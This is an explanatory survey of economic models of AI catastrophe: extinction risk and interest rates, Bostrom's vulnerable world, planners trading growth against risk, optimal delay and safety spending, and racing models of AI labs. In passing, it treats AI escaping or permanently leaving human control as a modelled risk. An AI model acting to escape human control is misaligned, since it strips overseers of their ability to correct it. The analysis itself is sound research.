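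Another problem is that the effect is small. In the formula, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate. The American 30-year rate moved more than that within 2022, from below zero in March to 1.6% in December, and few people would attribute that to extinction risk. Interest rates might reveal a widespread belief that the world will end soon, but they are unlikely to reveal a 1% yearly risk, even though that makes extinction more likely than not within a century.

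Even a reliable warning from interest rates would not do what a price usually does. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes more expensive, the people who use the most have the strongest reason to cut back. A higher interest rate would raise costs for a reckless lab, a careful lab and a bakery alike. It might still help a government decide how seriously to take the danger, and Chow and colleagues propose using it only for forecasting.

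### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that nobody can un-invent a technology.

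Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large organisation can produce. Suppose physics had instead let anyone set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would do it, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and they would soon destroy cities. No inventor or government chose the physics that prevented this, so Bostrom is right that luck played some part.

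Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world adopts much stronger policing and global government. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

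People can accept Bostrom's urn without accepting his remedies. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but still rejects the worldwide surveillance he considers necessary against some of them.

Comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn also understates how much researchers can foresee. They often see a danger coming and can sometimes develop the protection first. Earlier inventions can also make later ones safer, as vaccines do for research on viruses. Bostrom allows for some of this by saying that a protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. But the comparison gives us no way to know how many black balls there are, or whether AI is one.

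### How much a clean record proves

Engler and Fischer (2024) argue in *Drawing blanks and winning* that if Bostrom's hypothesis is correct, someone needs to assess the risk that comes with invention. A record without disasters puts an upper limit on that risk, but the limit is often surprisingly high.

If each trial has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *p* that the record still allows at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would have had less than a one in 20 chance of happening.

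The 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied caused no catastrophe. By the statistical rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 10% per release. Ruling out a risk of 1% per release would take about 300 safe releases, and ruling out one in a million would take three million. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but those 81 years rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.7%.

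The rule gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate. The true risk from those 30 releases may have been zero, and anyone who understands how the models worked has better reasons to think so than the count provides. The rule mainly shows that the count alone gives little reassurance.

It also assumes that the trials are alike, but each new AI model can do more than the one before. Thirty safe crossings by car are weak evidence that a bridge will hold a train. And the record would contain no human extinctions however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to check it after one.

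### When experts miscalculate

Experts may be able to calculate the risk directly if the past is a poor guide. Nuclear physicists tried this twice and got the more important question right.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first test, in 1945, confirmed this. According to one account that Polborn quotes, Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, had decided to stop if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth exceeded about three in a million, and it was slightly lower.

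The second calculation was for Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. According to Bostrom, scientists expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8 million, but it was 15 million. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, and the other contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

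The range of 4 to 8 million covered the uncertainty within the physicists' model but left out the chance that the model was wrong. Polborn makes the same criticism of Compton's limit, which he calls "pure fantasy". In a simulation of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the risk depends on how likely the scientists are to have chosen the wrong simulation.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model puts the risk at three in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total is:

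0.99 × 0.000003 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, about 34 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. So we should trust very small risk estimates only when we have strong independent reasons to trust the model.

AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists were because they have no accepted theory for calculating the chance of a catastrophe. But a government ran both nuclear projects, so the mistake at Castle Bravo is a reason to doubt government experts as well as company ones. It doesn't by itself favour state control.

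### Was every technology called an exception?

Defenders of markets can reply that people said earlier technologies were too dangerous for the usual rules, and were usually wrong. In the 1970s geneticists worried that moving genes between organisms might create uncontrollable germs. They paused some experiments, agreed on precautions at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and carried on without catastrophe. In 2008 some people feared that a new particle accelerator near Geneva would create a black hole. Some false alarms also did harm, since fear of nuclear power probably killed people by keeping coal plants open.

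This is evidence that should lower anyone's confidence in a new alarm, but even a record of nothing but false alarms leaves room for a substantial risk. If people had raised 20 serious alarms about the end of civilisation and all 20 had been false, up to 14% of such alarms could still be true at 95% confidence. A common way to get a central estimate is to add one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false one to the record. This gives one in 22, or about 5%, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

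A second version of the reply is that if any possibility of ruin is enough to forbid a technology, the same argument can forbid anything. Someone could object to building AI because it might kill everyone, and to banning it because we might need it to stop a pandemic. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by a tiny probability still gives an infinite loss, so both objections would be decisive and we could neither build AI nor refrain from building it.

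The careful critics accept this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who is probably the best-known person to warn of extinction from AI, agreed in a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib that only probabilities matter and a bare possibility means nothing. Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology. He thinks it is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

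The case for treating AI differently therefore needs evidence that the probability is fairly high. Much of the evidence is opinion. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Polborn cites a poll at a 2023 meeting of chief executives in which 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

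Neither number measures the risk. The researchers who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't, and most chief executives have no special knowledge of AI. Experts have also badly underestimated what a technology could do. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper and, while out walking, thought of the chain reaction that later made it practical.

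Still, the survey is unusual, because railway engineers didn't think there was a one in ten chance that trains would kill everybody. When many of the people who work on a technology say there is such a risk, the history of alarms from outsiders is a weaker guide.

### Market supporters who make an exception for AI

Some of the people most worried about AI otherwise like markets. Yudkowsky has broadly libertarian views on most technology, but he wants an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. His main reason is that he rejects the assumption that errors can be corrected. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and studying what went wrong, but he thinks the first serious failure of an AI much more intelligent than people would leave nobody alive to study it.

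Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's optimism and thinks that delaying most technology does great harm. He makes an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes humans, and he doubts that we can learn much about that risk from experience with ordinary tools. He is also wary of giving one government or company control of AI. He therefore prefers to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as better cybersecurity and protection against disease, and wants to prepare for a temporary slowdown of AI in case one becomes necessary.

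Yudkowsky and Buterin agree that AI is an exception but disagree about how much central power they would accept to deal with it. Other libertarians often object that regulation would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, an online discussion, replies that most libertarians who want AI regulated already know this and have decided that extinction would be worse. To change their minds, a critic would have to show that concentrated power makes extinction more likely or leads to something just as bad.

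The Econlib post that Yudkowsky was replying to comes closer to doing that. According to the post, AI could plausibly be dangerous, but only because many governments will build dangerous AI on purpose. If so, moving control from companies to the state could increase the risk that the regulation was supposed to reduce.

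## How much catastrophic risk would the benefits justify?

An AI capable enough to escape human control could probably also find cures for diseases, so the greatest dangers and benefits may well arrive together. If so, slowing AI would mean losing income and lives that cures could have saved. To judge whether the market develops AI too fast, we need some idea of how fast an imaginary decision-maker who counted everybody's interests would go. Economists call this decision-maker a planner.

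### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the planner one choice, which is how many years to run a powerful AI. (He is not the Jones who wrote with Summers, and a journal published his paper in 2024.) Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and carries a hazard *δ* of killing everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for good. The planner should continue as long as:

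*δ* × *v* < *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the US is typically valued at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The expected loss from another year is then 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the year is worth the risk.

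As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption. Setting today's consumption *c* at 1, here is the calculation for two common functions:

| | Every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction | Every doubling adds half as much as the last |
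| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | 6 + ln *c* | 7 − 1/*c* |
| Value of a year of life, *v* | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Consumption when *v* = 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of AI use | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

The planner in the left-hand column accepts a one in three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. In the right-hand column, satisfaction is already 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

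Economists describe the difference with a number, *γ*, which is 1 on the left and 2 on the right. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate from the research literature. With that value, Jones's model gives about eight years of AI and an 8% risk.

The answer is just as sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of consumption, more than the gain, so the planner never starts. Jones says his two hazard rates are "completely made up", and nobody knows the true figure well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

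People would also disagree about how much risk to accept, even if they agreed on the facts. Someone very poor gains more from extra income and might reasonably accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse. But extinction would kill them both, so they can't each choose their own level of risk.

### Longer lives change the answer

AI might also help people live longer. In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

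| *γ* | Faster growth only | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that the planner discounts the future by another 1%, which makes a life worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at today's value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone justify a 25% risk.

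If *γ* is 2, a planner who used the 10% median risk estimate from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers would reject an AI that only made people rich but accept one that doubled their lifespans. This assumes that the only alternative is never adopting AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the harm from delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might eventually prevent most such deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, since refusing treatment is dangerous too.

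His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

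Waiting is usually better than either launching at once or giving up. In Bostrom's model about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait lowers it by five percentage points, which is worth the deaths. If it starts at 5%, a year's wait lowers it by only half a point, which isn't. These are some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

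| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress. If it makes none, waiting achieves nothing, and if progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If the risk is 50% and safety doesn't improve, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

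Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the scenarios he considers, he therefore recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release. This plan requires someone who can stop at the right moment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

He also points out that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

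### What a delay might buy

The value of waiting depends on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan explores this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), using a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way.

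The lab could instead spend a period on safety alone before following the same development path. Its supply of chips would grow in the meantime, so it could maintain the original pace with a smaller share of them and use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

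The scenario can also include a hazard limit of about 1% a month and a deadline that allows at most a year of delay, so that a rival can't catch up. To meet the limit, safety research must halve the hazard almost six times. At about three months per halving, that takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

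These results assume a 75% risk, which many experts would reject. But they still show why agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't settle how long to wait. Two people who accept the 75% figure could disagree about a one-year pause because they disagree about what researchers would achieve in that year.

### How much to spend on safety

A planner can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety. Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

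American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of national income a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases Jones considers in his full model, spending at least 1% a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

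For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year, less than half of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It is very unclear whether anyone could spend that much well. There may not be enough capable researchers, and some of the money would probably go to work that is labelled as safety research but does little to reduce the risk. But the estimate doesn't require safety research to be very effective. According to *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a newsletter that summarises the paper, Jones would still spend 5.9% of national income in a case where the effort removes only a fifth of the risk.

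### Learning before committing

Society may have to use AI to learn how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly industries should adopt such a technology. A hypothetical example shows why the answer depends on whether industries can stop using it later.

Suppose a technology, if safe, would bring each of 100 industries a gain of 1 a year for ten years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case an industry that has adopted it can't give it up and loses 30. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per industry, which is better than never adopting it. But if a year's trial in a few industries would reveal whether the technology is harmful, the others can wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 for each industry that waits.

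If the industries could drop the technology after losing only 3 if it proved harmful, adopting it now would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, and they should not wait. So the case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible as well as on its size.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, slower adoption can be better when the technology improves faster. This is surprising because delay then forgoes more benefits, but the damage would also be greater if the technology turned out to be harmful.

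The argument works best for harms such as fraud or misuse, which a trial could reveal without causing a disaster. Trials are less useful against extinction because early versions of an AI may give little warning of it.

### How faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner question whether slowing technology makes people safer. They separate *state risk*, which comes from having a technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing it. The use of nuclear weapons is a state risk because it could happen in any year that the weapons exist. The possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere was a transition risk. Gan compares the two to mountaineering. A faster climber spends fewer days at high altitude but still has to climb every dangerous stretch.

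Moving faster therefore reduces state risk if safer technology lies ahead. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year. Jumping ten years ahead avoids a risk of about 1.1% and raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from 65% to 65.7%. Standing still would eventually lead to catastrophe, because the hazard would never fall.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. In their model, a poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one gives up some consumption to be safer. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which economists have also proposed for pollution. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if *γ* is above 1, which means that extra consumption loses its appeal quickly enough.

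Their result for state risk assumes that all technology speeds up together and that governments respond well. If protective measures arrive on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, the risk can rise, and in one of their examples catastrophe becomes certain. A race between AI labs could be closer to this case, since labs can train models faster but can't make legislatures or safety researchers keep up. For transition risk, acceleration may raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

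A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. In that case, growth wouldn't bring the safety the model predicts.

In a 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular. They also say that their work isn't a case against regulating risky technologies.

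### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, though he has said in an online discussion of the paper that he wouldn't argue this is the correct view. Suppose humanity could last a million years. A ten-year delay would use up ten of those years, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10,000 years on average. Someone who gives every future year equal weight should therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety.

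In Jones's model, a planner who gives the future more weight may accept either less risk or more. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases. But if AI halves the death rate permanently, future people also live longer, and the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. That result depends on adding up years of life across generations. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild, should accept less risk than his tables give.

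Philosophers Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of the distant future, because doing so could demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This makes the case for safety spending less controversial than the case for a long pause, since it doesn't require people to agree on how much future generations matter.

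### The best pace and the market's pace

If the best plan takes two years longer than technically necessary, it doesn't follow that the market is too fast. Labs might take the extra two years anyway if chips arrived late or customers refused to buy unreliable models. To show that the market gets the pace wrong, we would need evidence about the pace firms choose, which may differ from a planner's because firms have rivals.

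Even if the best plan is to develop AI at full speed, because so many people would die during a delay, firms might still go too slowly, since they keep only a small share of the benefits of their inventions. They might also go at the right speed but spend far too little on safety.

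## Why would firms race towards a danger they share?

A catastrophe would ruin every lab, including the one that caused it, so each lab has a reason to be careful even if nobody forces it to be. But a lab that spends an extra year on safety may let its rivals overtake it, and one of them could cause the catastrophe anyway. The careful lab would then have given up its chance of success without making itself much safer.

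Researchers have turned this reasoning into mathematical models. The three below explain how sensible firms could take risks that all of them would rather avoid, but they don't prove that real firms behave this way. Each assumes that whoever finishes first wins something valuable, and some economists doubt that this is true of AI.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

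A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Commercial labs are presumably in between, since their staff would also benefit from a cure that a competitor found.

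Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They know only that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
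- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Each team keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

The formula shows why extra teams are dangerous. A team avoids cutting corners mainly because doing so could cause a disaster that ruins its own victory. With more rivals, it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams each choose 1/5, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

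In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between rival groups and when skill matters more relative to risk-taking. They therefore suggest building trust between the groups and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

### The danger of knowing who is ahead

Information can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *μ* is 2.

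| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes risks with safety. If all the teams happen to be weak, the winner will be one that took those risks.

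When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*, which is the probability that its AI works. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level of *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It is therefore willing to give up only if the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, but one who is only 0.1 ahead has to accept a 90% risk of disaster to stay in front.

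More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The result about information depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck affect the outcome too, and found that races are usually less dangerous when small leads matter less. Learning about a rival can then reduce the danger, because competitors who discover that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, though those who discover that they are close have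 more.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the safest case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Labs know much more about each other today, since they publish test results for most of the models they release. By this reasoning, that knowledge could make them more or less careful, depending on how close they are to each other and how much a small lead is worth.

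### Racing for something worse than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions slow a team down directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it has less to spend on speed, so it reaches AGI later and is less likely to be first.

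If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The logic is similar to that of the earlier model, since a firm's own precautions help only if its AI arrives first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer than this, but when there are more, they expect to lose and race anyway. As a made-up example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose also that competition raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% with two firms to 60% with five.

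| | Two firms | Five firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe | 20% | 60% |
| Expected value to a firm if it arrives first | +60 | −20 |
| Expected value to a firm if a rival arrives first | −20 | −60 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 20 if it succeeds, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm can't stop the others by dropping out, and it expects to lose 60 if one of them succeeds, so it stays in the race. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago, gave the same explanation in an interview with its Harris School of Public Policy (2026). She said a catastrophe would harm firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win.

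*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In some other models, firms hold back when the danger is great enough.

This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They may want everyone to slow down but think that slowing down on their own would achieve little. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may support common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a lab's call for regulation may be sincere even if it also serves the lab's interests.

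### When extra resources help

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more, even though richer firms can afford to spend more on both speed and safety.

The effect reverses there because extra resources for everybody raise the value of what a firm gives up by hurrying. More spending on speed tends to end the race sooner, so the firm loses whatever it could have expected from letting the race continue. Suppose the race will end in ten years and is worth 10 to each firm on average. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth 6.1 today. If the extra resources bring the end forward to five years from now, it is worth 7.8. Each firm then has more to lose from a reckless finish, so it has a stronger reason to spend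 on safety.

Suppose the average outcome is a loss of 10. Bringing it forward raises the expected loss from 6.1 to 7.8. This makes letting the race continue less attractive, so each firm has a stronger reason to gamble on winning the prize itself. The effect reverses when the average outcome is worth zero.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of limiting labs' access to chips. Limits could reduce the danger in an industry with many desperate competitors, but they could also make firms spend less on safety if there are only a few and they still expect to gain. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. This is nearly the opposite of ordinary competition policy, which tries to keep markets open to new firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

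Nobody knows whether the number of frontier labs today is above or below the critical number. The answer depends on how dangerous AGI would be and how much the winner would gain, so two people who disagree about either could recommend opposite policies for the same dozen companies.

### How much safety a month must buy

In the November working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much safer an extra month would have to make AI for a lab to accept the delay. The model adds rival labs to the scenario in Gan's earlier paper, which has an 18-month path to AI that outperforms top experts.

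Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab.

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and calls the reduction from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. If it is 1%, the month lowers this total by 0.01. The other quantities are:

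- *N*, the number of labs, which is 3.
- *r*, the discount rate, or how much less success is worth if it comes a month later. Gan uses 0.25%, which is 3% a year.
- *κ* (the Greek letter kappa), which measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Gan uses 0.075. A one-year lead then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- *π*, the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan uses 0.5. (It has nothing to do with circles.) The labs share the other half equally, whoever wins.

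Suppose all the labs are level and one considers taking a month longer. It would lose *r* because its success would come later, and it would also be less likely to win the prize. In a contest of this kind, a one-month change alters a lab's chance of winning by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), which is 1.67 percentage points with three labs. The prize is worth one and a half times the total a lab can expect to receive, so the lower chance of winning reduces that total by 2.5%. In general, this reduction is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

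In return, the lab gets only part of the safety that a month could buy. Its own system accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, and the other labs haven't slowed down. If *V* is the value of a month, the lab stops slowing down when:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

If a common rule slowed all the labs together, nobody would lose ground and the whole hazard would fall. The hurdle would then be only *r*. The difference between racing and a common rule therefore has two parts:

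| Why a lab resists another month of delay | Formula | With three labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success comes later | *r* | 0.25% |
| Slowing alone removes only 1/*N* of the hazard | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| Rivals gain ground in the contest for the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5% |
| Total | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.25% |

So a racing lab accepts another month only if it is worth about 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% that labs under a common rule would require.

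### What the race costs in Gan's scenario

These hurdles lead to very different speeds and risks:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
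| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Gan also considers a case where racing leads to a lower chance of catastrophe, 25%. A common rule then cuts that chance to about 4%, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%.

The common rule almost stops capability research, but the labs still finish in under six years because they keep adding computers. It is hard to imagine companies or governments keeping up such a rule. The version with a 12-month limit may be a better guide to what a real agreement could achieve, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

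As in the other models, more labs make the race more dangerous. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Unlike in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' experiment, each new lab in Gan's brings its own computers instead of taking some from the others. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many labs share it. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

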